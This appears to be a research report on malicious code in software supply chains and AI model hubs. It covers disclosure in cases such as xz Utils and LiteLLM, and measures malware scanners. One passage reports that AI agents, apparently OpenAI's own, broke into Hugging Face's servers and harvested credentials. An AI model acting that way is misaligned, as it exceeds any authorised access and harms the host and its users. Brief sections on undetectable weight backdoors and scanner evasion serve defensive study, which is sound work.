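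According to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting flatmap-stream package, versions*, right9ctrl removed the dependency a week after planting it and published the result as version 4.0.0. Someone who inspected the newest version would have found it clean, while npm still offered 3.3.6.

On 20 November a user named Ayrton Sparling opened a public issue, a post on the project's discussion page, to ask about the odd dependency. There was no private phase, so the new owner could read the post as easily as anyone else. Snyk, a company that tracks vulnerable packages, reported that people quickly realized the code was malicious.

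Even so, npm did not remove it until 26 November, six days after the finding became public. According to npm, its security team first heard of the problem that morning. One developer who had looked into the package disputes this. He says he filed a report on npm's website about a day after Sparling's post, got an error page, and then tried to alert the company on Twitter during the Thanksgiving holiday.

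Grander and Tal, in *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor*, put the number of downloads at 8 million. Spread evenly over the 78 days from planting to removal, that is about 100,000 a day, or roughly 600,000 during the six days of delay. Nearly all of those downloads were harmless because the payload had a narrow target. A payload that ran everywhere, like the reverse shell that Ali and Case found, would have done far more damage during the same delay.

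When npm did act, it removed flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6, and took over ownership of event-stream so that right9ctrl could not publish there again. Other companies added their own blocks, including Microsoft, whose *Blocking malicious event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* (2018) announced one for Azure DevOps, its service for building software. Copay at first said that it had released no builds with the malicious code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0 contained it. Copay was a victim with no evident reason to mislead anyone, so a finder shouldn't treat a mistaken denial as a sign of guilt.

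### xz Utils: a maintainer who planted the backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat include in their systems. The distributors call the original project "upstream", because they take its releases, build them and deliver them to their own users. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a developer, noticed that remote logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using too much processor time. A refused login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to liblzma, the compression library in xz.

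Freund reported his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), a message to a public security mailing list. The release files for xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a line that was missing from the project's public source code. When a distributor built the package, that line started a hidden script, which assembled malicious code from two files disguised as test data. The finished library redirected a function that the login server uses to check a user's cryptographic key. Freund had not worked out exactly what the attacker could do with this, but he thought it likely to allow some form of access without a valid login. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates version 5.6.0 to late February and version 5.6.1 to 9 March.

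Freund thought that either the maintainer who had added the files was directly involved or somebody had badly compromised the maintainer's computer. The hidden code in 5.6.0 had caused crashes in some configurations and errors in Valgrind, a tool for finding memory mistakes. Over several weeks, the maintainer tried to work around these problems, discussed the "fixes" on mailing lists, and adjusted the malicious code for 5.6.1. Freund therefore considered a compromised computer the less likely explanation.

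He explained in his message why he had not notified the vendor: "Given the apparent upstream involvement I have not reported an upstream bug." He had at first believed that Debian's own package was at fault, so he sent a preliminary report to Debian's security team. This was ordinary CVD, since on that theory Debian was the vendor. When he realised that the problem came from upstream, he wrote to distros@, a private list for the security teams of operating system distributors. One distributor notified CISA, and Red Hat assigned a CVE ID.

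Freund doesn't date the private notices, so it is unclear exactly how long the secrecy lasted. It must have been less than the five weeks or so between the release of 5.6.0 and his public message of 29 March. The private phase gave distributors a head start, and Freund (2024), in *Re*, a follow-up the same day, agreed that private feedback had also improved his wording before he posted. He apologised for publishing just before a holiday weekend for many people.

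The public message included the extracted malicious code and a script by Vegard Nossum to check whether a system was likely to be vulnerable. Nobody waited for a fix from xz, and the message did not include one. Linux Compatible collected notices from Debian, Gentoo, Arch, Kali and Fedora. Fortunately, few distributors had yet moved the new versions beyond pre-release systems.

Users then had to decide which older version was safe. One list member asked whether going back to a release before 5.6.0 was enough. Liguori (2024), in *Re*, replied 37 minutes after Freund's post that he would not trust anything from the project's site, including older files. The attacker clearly had the key used to prove that files come from the project, and could have altered old releases and signed them again. Distributors that had kept their own copies of earlier releases could compare the site's files against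 them.

GitHub, which hosted the source code, disabled the repository. This cut off access to the malicious files, but it also broke the links in Freund's message to the changes he described. The next day, Patrakov (2024) reposted the links in *Re*, pointing them to a copy on another site. If nobody had kept a copy, outside analysts would have lost the public record of what the maintainer changed and when.

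### node-ipc: an owner who sabotaged his own package

node-ipc is an npm package that lets programs exchange messages. In March 2022, in protest at Russia's invasion of Ukraine, its owner, who uses the name RIAEvangelist, released versions that attacked some of its users. The code estimated where a computer was from its IP address. If the answer was Russia or Belarus, it overwrote the user's files with a heart emoji, according to NIST's *CVE-2022-23812 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database.

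The maintainer of node-ipc published the destructive code, and CNCF's *npm Library ‘node-ipc’ Sabotaged with npm Library ‘peacenotwar’ in Protest* classifies the incident as a case of a malicious maintainer. Security Affairs' *node-ipc NPM Package sabotage to protest Ukraine invasion* dates the first destructive version to 7 March, with another about ten hours later. Computing's *Open source dev sabotages own library to target Russian and Belarusian users* gives 8 March and adds that the owner changed their mind within hours. Version 10.1.3 no longer contained the destructive code.

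The known reports were public from the start. MITRE's *Malicious Package* (2022), the official CVE record, links to two issues on the project's page and was published on 16 March, eight or nine days after the destructive release. MidSpike's warning, *RIAEvangelist/node-ipc is malware / protestware*, identified the exact range of malicious changes. Someone may have contacted the owner privately before these reports, but the accounts include no record of this.

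By the time the CVE record appeared, anyone who installed the newest version was safe from the file-wiping code. In Householder and Spring's model, the fix was ready before the public knew, which normally counts as a success. But people who had lost files still needed to learn why, and users had to decide whether to accept further updates from the person who had written the attack. Version 11.0.0 added his new package, peacenotwar, which placed a message about the war on users' desktops. He presented it as a non-violent protest and a "non-destructive example" of why developers should control the packages they depend on.

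PortSwigger's *GUI-rilla warfare* reports that the command-line tool for Vue.js, a popular framework for building web pages, depended indirectly on node-ipc, and that the tool's maintainers released corrected versions. CNCF notes that developers also debated what to do about the node-ipc owner's other packages, which had a combined 4 million downloads. No one had found anything malicious in those packages, but developers worried about who could update them, and patching node-ipc did not address that.

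### Who did the vendor's work

| Case | Who controlled the releases | Who heard first | Length of secrecy | Who protected users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Honest company with intruders in its build system | The company, from FireEye, though the FBI had already phoned it | Five days at most | FireEye and its partners, then the company, with an NSA check |
| event-stream | Stranger with legitimate ownership | Everyone, through a public issue | None, but six days until removal | npm |
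| xz Utils | Trusted maintainer, probably complicit | Debian, then a private list of distributors | Not dated, under five weeks | Linux distributors |
| node-ipc | The owner, complicit | Everyone, as far as is known | None known | The owner in part, Snyk, and dependent projects |

Only SolarWinds did most of a vendor's usual work itself, although FireEye told the public first. In the event-stream case, npm could stop distribution within minutes once its staff knew about the malicious code, because every download came from its servers, but it could not repair the Copay wallets that users had already installed.

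The Linux distributors were better placed than npm because they build their own packages from upstream releases. They could return to an earlier version of xz and send it to users through their normal updates without the xz project's cooperation. A model host's position is closer to npm's, because most people who use shared AI models download them directly from the host, with no distributor in between to rebuild or hold back a release.

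Government agencies were most useful when the producer was a company with records to preserve and customers to reassure. The FBI asked SolarWinds to keep its records, and the NSA tested the repaired version. CISA also learned of the xz backdoor, but users learned which versions to avoid from Freund's message and the distributors' notices.

Public posting had mixed results. Freund posted after distributors had time to prepare, and told readers what to check. Sparling also posted publicly about event-stream, but the registry took six days to respond. The people who can act on a public warning may not see it, so someone who posts one should also contact the registry or host directly and confirm that a person has received the message.

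### What the finders knew when they chose

These choices were harder at the time than they look now. Sparling had found a strange dependency, and the ownership transfer became widely known only afterwards. FireEye could prove that Orion contained an implant, but SolarWinds and its investigators found the tool that had inserted it only later, when they searched the build environment. Freund left open the possibility that someone had compromised the xz maintainer's computer. Only node-ipc's owner openly said the protest was his. A rule that applied only to complicit producers would have been of little use to Sparling, FireEye and Freund when they had to act.

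These four incidents are known only because somebody discovered them, often through small mistakes by the attacker. Freund was looking into a half-second delay, and FireEye's investigation began with an unexpected phone registration. A more careful attacker might have left neither clue. If a finder has ever reported planted code privately to the person who planted it, and that person quietly removed the evidence, there may be no public account. The four incidents therefore can't show what fraction of suspect producers are complicit, or how often a private report to one goes wrong. Much of the SolarWinds story also comes from the company and its lawyers, who had reason to present its response favourably.

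Within those limits, we can fairly guess from the record what a private report to the producer would have risked in each case. With SolarWinds, the main danger was that an email describing SUNBURST could have reached intruders with access to the company's Office 365 systems. They might then have moved deeper into their victims' networks or destroyed evidence before anyone else knew. A phone call would have carried less of that risk. Leaving the company out altogether would also have had a drawback, since customers needed a working version of Orion and only SolarWinds could build one.

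A private message to the owner of event-stream would have gone to right9ctrl, who had already removed the malicious dependency from the newest version, 4.0.0. The owner could have pointed the finder to that version and closed the matter, leaving the malicious version, 3.3.6, on npm.

The xz maintainer had already responded to crashes and error reports by releasing a version that patched the symptoms and removed more of the malicious code's internal names. A detailed private report about slow logins would have shown the maintainer what to fix next, perhaps before the backdoor spread from pre-release systems to ordinary servers. Not notifying the maintainer did users little harm, because distributors could go back to an older release.

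A private report to the owner of node-ipc would have carried less risk, since he withdrew the destructive code within hours anyway. But he would then have decided what users learned about the code, and his description of the project stressed peaceful protest.

In these cases, wrongly trusting the producer could have done more harm than wrongly suspecting it. If the xz maintainer had been innocent, Freund's silence would only have delayed the report to them by a few days. But giving SolarWinds 90 days' notice would have given the intruders three months' warning if they were reading its email. FireEye reduced both risks by giving one day's notice, which gave the company time to start on a fix and left anyone reading its email only a day to react.

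## Reported cases of malicious models, datasets and AI packages

Many of the malicious AI models reported so far came from accounts with no organisation behind them, so the finder could report them only to the host. Malicious packages more often carried the name of an honest team, and that team could help once someone reached it.

### Models from throwaway accounts

In early 2024 the software company JFrog was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, JFrog reported around 100 models with harmful payloads, most of them PyTorch files. The "backdoor" in the title means remote access to a computer, not behaviour trained into a model. JFrog excluded false positives from its count, but wrote that most "malicious" payloads on the site came from researchers or bug hunters showing that they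 could run code. One of these opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog doesn't say how many of the 100 were such demonstrations, so the number of real attacks could be much lower.

The model that JFrog examined most closely could have been an attack or a researcher's test. A new user called baller423 uploaded a file that opened a reverse shell to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network. After that model disappeared, JFrog found the same payload with other server addresses, including in an upload by an account called star23, who had written on the description page that nobody should download it. JFrog set up a honeypot, an isolated computer stocked with fake passwords, and connected it to one of the servers. Nobody sent it a command, and the connection ended after a day.

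JFrog suspected that researchers had made these models, and criticised the researchers for publishing a payload that connected to a real server. Hugging Face blocked another star23 model after several users reported it, but the one with the warning was still online when JFrog wrote about it. JFrog gives no upload dates or download counts for any of the models.

A finder doesn't need to know the uploader's motive before reporting a file like this, because anyone who loads it gives the uploader control of their computer, whether the uploader is a criminal or a student. Removing the file also does little harm. Nobody depends on a model that exists only to open a connection, and a researcher who had a good reason for uploading it can explain that to the host afterwards.

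About a year later ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more models containing reverse shells. One was named ballr7, similar to the names in JFrog's cases. The pickle file in each model ran its payload first and then failed with an error. Python executes pickle instructions one at a time, so the connection was already open when the error occurred. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model. ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI. It reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed its scanner to handle broken files.

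Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates from screenshots that two malicious models had been online for more than eight months. Nearly all of that time passed before they were reported. They may not have harmed anyone, because the uploader had compressed them in a format that PyTorch's normal loading function doesn't open. A victim would have had to unpack the file first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like tests of a new method because they didn't imitate any popular model.

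The model with 108 downloads that Ali and Case found did imitate a real one, as the advisory *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes. An account called NoSpaceAvailable uploaded the model on 27 March 2026, with a configuration file describing a Qwen2 language model. The weights file was only 10.2 KB. By the advisory's estimate, real weights with those dimensions would be about 300 MB, roughly 30,000 times as large. The uploader changed the repository twelve times in two days, the last five times within 11 minutes, which suggests someone was still adjusting the payload.

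The finders discovered the model on 30 March and reported it that day to Hugging Face. They also reported it to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, because the payload connected to a server hosted there. Hugging Face removed the repository, which stopped new downloads, but it couldn't disconnect computers on which someone had already loaded the file. AWS could shut down the attacker's server and keep its records. The advisory doesn't give the hour of the removal or describe what AWS did. According to the advisory, anyone who loaded the model should treat the computer as compromised and replace every password and key on it.

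A host can also know about a dangerous file and leave it available. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository, test-lora-weights, that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but anyone could still download. Loading its files ran commands that identified the machine and its user, collected environment variables (settings where programs often keep passwords), and contacted several outside servers. Ali reported the repository on 5 May 2026 and asked Hugging Face to remove it and check the account's other uploads. Two years earlier, JFrog had described the same practice of labelling files without blocking downloads. A label helps people who visit the page, but a developer whose program fetches the model by name may not see it.

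On 7 May, two days after Ali's report, HiddenLayer found a much more visible fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and included a script that downloaded and ran a password-stealing program on Windows computers. The repository was among the most popular on the site, with over 200,000 downloads in a day. HiddenLayer thought somebody had probably inflated that figure, so it isn't a reliable measure of how many people ran the script. A false count may still have helped the attacker, since popularity makes a repository look safe.

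OpenAI could have confirmed that the page was not its own, but it did not control the account. HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face and, with no producer's fix to wait for, published its warning the same afternoon, while the repository was still on the trending list.

### Malware stored in dataset repositories

Attackers have also used Hugging Face's dataset repositories to store malware aimed at people who had nothing to do with AI. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes a campaign that began with TrustBastion, a phone app that posed as a security tool. Once installed, the app prompted the user to update it. If the user accepted, it downloaded a second app from a Hugging Face dataset repository. The second app could record the screen and steal passwords for payment services such as Alipay and WeChat.

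The attackers abused Hugging Face to host phone apps. This was not data poisoning, because no model was trained on the files. They probably chose Hugging Face because security tools are less likely to block traffic from well-known sites.

The campaign shows that removing a repository may achieve little if the attacker can open another. Bitdefender captured a download on 25 November 2025. When Bitdefender examined the repository, it was about 29 days old and had more than 6,000 recorded changes. A new, slightly different version of the malicious app appeared roughly every 15 minutes, so a list of known bad files would soon have been out of date. The repository went offline at the end of December, and another soon appeared with the same code under the name Premium Club.

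Bitdefender contacted Hugging Face before publishing, and Hugging Face quickly took the datasets down. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) had reported the removal by 2 February. Bitdefender does not give a download count, but it published the addresses of the attackers' servers, which defenders could block even if the files moved again.

### Packages that AI developers install

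A malicious package can reach many more people than an obscure model because other software installs it automatically. In December 2022, someone attacked PyTorch this way without access to the project's accounts. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions released each day, needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own server. The attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and Python's installer fetched that package instead because it gave PyPI precedence. This is called dependency confusion.

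PyTorch reports that people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the false package. When a program imported the package, it collected environment variables, the keys used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent them disguised as DNS queries, the requests that computers make to look up internet addresses. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

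PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December and published a warning the next day. It withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton, renamed its own package, and registered the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it. It also had to ask PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the old name. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* notes that the creator of the false package claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the stolen data. Nobody had verified these claims, so Wiz still advised users to replace any exposed keys.

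In the Ultralytics attack two years later, the malicious releases came from the real project. Ultralytics publishes a popular computer vision package and uses GitHub Actions, a service that runs tasks automatically, to build and publish new versions. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), an attacker tampered with files that this build process had stored for reuse. The process then built versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with malicious code that made victims' computers mine cryptocurrency. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, date the attack to 4 to 7 December 2024 and report that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours.

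Users noticed the problem before the company announced anything. One reported that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*), and another complained that the package was using all of a computer's processing power. These public reports about an honest producer exposed the problem within days.

The attacker then used an old PyPI access token that Ultralytics had not cancelled to publish two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. PyPI could tell the two rounds apart because the project's normal process left a signed record of where each release came from, and the later releases had no such record. Versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 are not on PyPI's list of affected releases, so a user could have moved to a clean version and then received malware in the next update. An honest producer can be wrong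 when it says it has fixed the problem, because it may have missed a stolen password or token.

LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, was attacked in March 2026. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and LiteLLM had not pinned it to a specific version. The scanner also ran where it could read the credentials for publishing on PyPI.

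At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded litellm version 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed by 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both versions stole passwords, cloud credentials and login keys. The second also contained a file that ran whenever Python started. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a mistake in this file exposed the attack. The file started another Python process, which ran the file again, and the processes multiplied until they crashed an engineer's computer.

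FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI, emailed the maintainers and opened a public issue on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates the issue to 11:48. At about 12:44, bots buried the discussion in comments, and somebody closed the issue from a maintainer's account. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* attributes this to the attackers, who also made public 70 private repositories belonging to the company behind LiteLLM. A thread about the discovery had already started on the forum Hacker News at 12:36, and people were tracking the attack in a new issue by 13:48.

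FutureSearch had also told PyPI, which could block the package without the maintainers' agreement, so FutureSearch did not have to depend on the hijacked account.

The sources disagree on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39, which would mean that PyPI blocked them at about 11:19. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first report arriving 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI received the reports and imposed the block. LiteLLM's figure would also place the block about half an hour before FutureSearch opened its issue.

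In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI received 13 reports through a button for flagging malware. It quarantined the package 72 minutes after the first report, which blocks installation during an investigation. If downloads came at an even rate, about 56,000 happened during those 72 minutes.

Once its staff had regained control, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, worked with PyPI to delete the malicious versions, and hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. It also compared earlier releases with its source code and published a list of those it had found clean. It released a new version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Much of this work required access to the company's records.

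The company also began signing its releases, starting with its Docker images, which are ready-to-run software packages. A digital signature lets users check that a file came from the holder of a particular key. The company wanted to expose any release that an attacker published with stolen credentials, as one had done in March.

On 21 October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM's release process. LiteLLM (2026) reports that its own system built, signed and published version 1.107.0 with malware inside. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have protected users. As with SolarWinds, it confirmed where the release came from, but not that the release process was free of tampering. LiteLLM withdrew the release and published its analysis two days later, warning that some of its earlier statements had been wrong. A finder should expect such mistakes in the first hours, even from an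 honest producer.

Attackers have also targeted packages published by AI model developers. LiteLLM's account of a wider campaign in May 2026 lists a malicious version (2.4.6) of `mistralai`, the package that programs use to access Mistral AI's models. The malware ran when a program imported the package. Aikido Security discovered the campaign on 11 May and also found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages.

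### Producers who could help

| Case | Who published it | Time available | Known downloads | Who heard from finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI models | Throwaway accounts | Over eight months, apparently | Not published | Hugging Face |
| False Qwen2 model | Throwaway account | About three days | 108 | Hugging Face and AWS |
| privacy-filter | Impersonator of OpenAI | Not published | Over 200,000, probably inflated | Hugging Face and the public |
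| TrustBastion files | Criminal group | Over a month, then a second repository | Not published | Hugging Face |
| torchtriton | Stranger using PyTorch's package name | About five days | Not published | PyTorch |
| Ultralytics | Attacker using the real project | Over 12 hours | Not published | The public, on GitHub |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Attacker using the real project | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 | PyPI, the maintainers and the public |

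How long a malicious file stays online is a poor guide to the harm it does. The fake Qwen2 model was downloaded 108 times in three days. At the average rate during the March attack, LiteLLM's malicious versions reached that number in about eight seconds. LiteLLM's popularity also exposed the attack quickly, because thousands of people were running the code and some of their machines malfunctioned. An obscure model can stay online for months because hardly anyone opens it, which also limits the harm unless the attacker made it for a particular victim.

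Reporting privately to the producer would have been pointless for the throwaway accounts, because nobody behind them could produce a clean version or warn legitimate users. ReversingLabs, HiddenLayer and Bitdefender all reported to Hugging Face, and nothing in their write-ups suggests that they lost anything by not contacting the uploader.

Leaving the producer out for long would have hurt users of PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM. PyTorch controlled the nightly builds that were pulling in the false package, and only Ultralytics and LiteLLM could cancel their own credentials. The finder could still report to both the producer and the host. PyPI could quarantine a package while its maintainers investigated and lift the quarantine later, as it did for LiteLLM the same evening. A mistaken quarantine would block downloads of an honest team's package for some hours.

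That harm would be significant for a package with 15 to 20 million installations a week, and a malicious rival could try to cause it with false reports. PyPI therefore gives more weight to reporters with a good record, whose reports can trigger a quarantine automatically. This is how PyPI stopped telnyx, another package that the same attackers hit that week, although it was still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

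### When the host is the victim

Reporting malicious content to its host works only if the host can act and the attacker doesn't control it. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face itself through a malicious dataset, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Hugging Face's servers process datasets after people upload them, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on a server, one involving a loading script and the other a configuration file that the server treated as a program. The intruders then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

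AI agents carried out the intrusion through many thousands of actions. Hugging Face did not know at the time who was running the agents. OpenAI later concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that they were probably its own. The harmful part of the dataset was again code, which targeted the machine that opened the dataset rather than any model trained on it.

Hugging Face reported in its disclosure that it "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users run on the site. It made a stronger claim about its own published packages and container images, the bundles of software that run its services: it said it had verified that they were clean. The claim about public files is weaker because an incomplete search could have missed tampering. Hugging Face does not explain how it checked those files, and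 it was still investigating whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

The statement is reassuring, but the victim made it within days of the discovery. The site has over two million models, and a complete check would have to compare each file with a record the intruders could not have changed.

Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Intruders who steal such tokens from a host can upload files through many producers' accounts. Each upload would look like an ordinary change by the producer, so a finder who saw one would probably suspect the producer before the host.

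A finder who has a copy of the model from before the intrusion can check whether someone altered the hosted file without going through the producer's account. She can compare the hashes of the two files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and for practical purposes any change to the file produces a different one. If the hashes differ and the repository's history shows no change, the file may have been altered in this way. She can also ask the producer to calculate the hash from its own stored copy. A hash displayed on the host's website is weaker evidence, since an intruder who can change the file might be able to change the hash as well.

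Reporting the result is harder, because the only contact in Hugging Face's disclosure is the company's own security email address. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the intruders could read that mailbox, but they did obtain several credentials for internal services. A finder who fears that the intruders still have access could phone someone at the company and keep the details out of email. She could also contact a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and the model's producer, who in this situation is probably a victim and could help. Hugging Face brought in outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so they could also receive evidence.

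### Backdoored weights and complicit developers

In every incident described here, the malicious content was ordinary code, even when it arrived in a file labelled as a model or stored as a dataset. None involved a confirmed backdoor in a model's weights or poisoned training examples. PyTorch, Ultralytics, LiteLLM and Mistral AI were all targets, and none of the incidents shows a major developer knowingly releasing malicious content.

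Models with backdoored weights may have been released without anyone noticing. People discovered the reported attacks because a machine crashed, a processor ran at full capacity, or a file contained a readable instruction to contact a stranger's server. A backdoor in a model's weights produces none of these signs, and a user who noticed a bad answer would probably take it for one of the mistakes language models often make.

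Evidence that the developer knew would be even harder to find, because the file alone doesn't show who was responsible. That evidence would probably have to come from the developer's training records or internal messages, which a complicit developer would have good reason to withhold.

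## Measurements of model hubs, scanners and responses to reports

Several research teams have systematically searched model hosts for malicious files. Their results give a rough idea of how common these files are and how often scanners' alarms are false. Two of the teams also recorded some of what happened after they reported their findings.

### Two kinds of scanner

A static scanner reads a file without loading it. For a pickle file, it lists the functions the file would import and compares them with a list of dangerous ones, such as those that run system commands. This is quick, with median times between 0.06 and 2.5 seconds per model for the four static scanners that Ali and Case timed.

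Static scanners make mistakes because a function's name doesn't show what the function is used for, and because no list of dangerous functions is complete. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,775 uses in models of `getattr`, a common Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Hugging Face labels `getattr` unsafe because it can be a route to more dangerous functions, but the study found no malicious uses of it.

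A runtime scanner loads the model on an isolated machine and records what happens. It can catch a payload that uses a function missing from every blocklist, but it misses one that never runs during the test. A payload may run only on a certain input or date, only with a package that the test machine lacks, or only on Windows.

Runtime scanners also raise false alarms, because ordinary software opens files and network connections too. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) traced 12,973 models from Hugging Face as they loaded. The team's tool, which later papers call ModelTracer, flagged 86 files, and the team judged 14 malicious. The other 72, or 84% of the alarms, had briefly opened a network socket reachable only from the same machine, probably to test its networking.

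ModelShield, the runtime scanner that Ali and Case built, is designed to avoid such mistakes. It links each system call to the step that triggered it while the model was loading or running. It also looks for sequences of actions, such as reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside server. This makes scanning slower, with a median time of 12.3 seconds per model.

An attacker can test a file against the public scanners before uploading it. In *ShadowPickle* (2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun report a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners for the most successful of their three new attacks.

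### How much malicious content the scans found

Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a financial technology company. MalHug is a static tool, but it also traces how data moves through code, for example from a command that collects system details to one that sends them out. It scanned 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. After manual review, the team counted 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset loading scripts. One script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and another sent a list of the computer's running processes to an outside server.

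Some of these 100 files were proofs of concept that researchers uploaded to show that an attack would work. Zhao and colleagues accept that such files do no direct harm but include them in the totals.

Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope (a host run by Alibaba) and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and classed two of them as real malware, test-lora-weights and a fake Qwen2 model containing a reverse shell. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models, of which they also classed two as real malware, making four for the whole project.

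Most of the remaining models were probably demonstrations. Of the 41 repositories, 33 have names containing "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution), which an attacker trying to fool someone would be unlikely to choose. Nine of them came from a single account.

| Scan of Hugging Face | Models | What counted | Found | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, to July 2024 | 705,991 | Harmful code, including demonstrations | 91 | 13 |
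| ModelTracer, 2024 | 12,973 | Any dangerous operation, such as running a command | 14 | 108 |
| ModelShield, March to May 2026 | 105,000 | A harmful action seen at runtime, including demonstrations | 41 | 39 |
| ModelShield, to August 2026 | 224,164 | The same | 105 | 47 |
| ModelShield, both periods | 329,164 | Only what the team called real malware | 4 | 1.2 |

The MalHug and ModelShield rates in this table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that malicious models became three times as common between 2024 and 2026. MalHug examined what was on the site in July 2024, so it missed models that had already been removed. ModelShield examined new uploads, often within a day or two. The tools also differ in what they can detect, and 133,058 of the repositories MalHug examined contained no model, which lowers its rate.

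The definition of "malicious" affects the measured rates even more. ModelTracer's 14 malicious files included one that listed the contents of a folder and another that printed "pwnd!". One of ModelShield's 41 ran `touch`, a command that creates an empty file. Counting only real malware lowers ModelShield's rate by a factor of more than thirty, but that count depends on the team's judgement of what each uploader intended.

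The choice of denominator can change a result just as much. Nine malicious loading scripts among 176,386 datasets is a rate of about one in 20,000, but the rate is about one in 730 among the 6,578 datasets that had a loading script.

Finding no malicious models on ModelScope and Kaggle is only weak evidence that they host less real malware than Hugging Face. At Hugging Face's rate for all malicious models, a scan of 40,000 models should find about 16, so the difference is probably real, but it may only mean that researchers prefer to upload their demonstrations to Hugging Face. At the rate for real malware in the same scan, the expected number is 0.8, so a scan would find none almost half the time even if real malware were equally common on all three hosts.

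None of these scans looked for backdoors in a model's weights, which take different tests to find.

### How well the tools did

Ali and Case ran four static scanners on the 41 malicious models. ModelScan caught 29% of them, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These figures can't show that ModelShield is better than the others, because the 41 are the models ModelShield found, and the comparison leaves out any malicious models it missed.

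They also tested the tools on another team's published collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, and the tools' ranking changed completely.

| Tool | Type | Caught, of ModelShield's 41 | Caught, of 84 in the test set | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Static | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | Static | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 38 | 82 | 91 |
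| ModelShield | Runtime | 41, by definition | 47 | 0 |

Fickling did badly on the test set because it couldn't read PyTorch's archive format. ModelShield missed 37 models, 23 of them because the payload ran but did nothing harmful. Of those 23, 16 only printed text. The people who built the test set counted all 23 as malicious, while ModelShield reports a model only if it detects harm. Nine other models needed Windows or a missing package, four had broken payloads, and one had no payload.

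In a smaller but fairer comparison than any other, Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 models and checked every file that at least one of them flagged. Of the 565 flagged files, 8 were malicious and the other 557, nearly 99%, were false alarms. ModelShield caught 5 of the 8 malicious files.

Many alarms are false because malicious models are rare. If a fraction *p* of models is malicious, and a scanner catches a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the chance that a flagged model is malicious is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In the test set, PickleScan caught 79 of 84 malicious models (*s* = 94%) and wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones (*f* = 6.3%). If 39 models in 100,000 were malicious, as in ModelShield's main scan, PickleScan would flag about 37 of them along with some 6,300 harmless ones. A flagged model would therefore have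 a 0.6% chance of being malicious.

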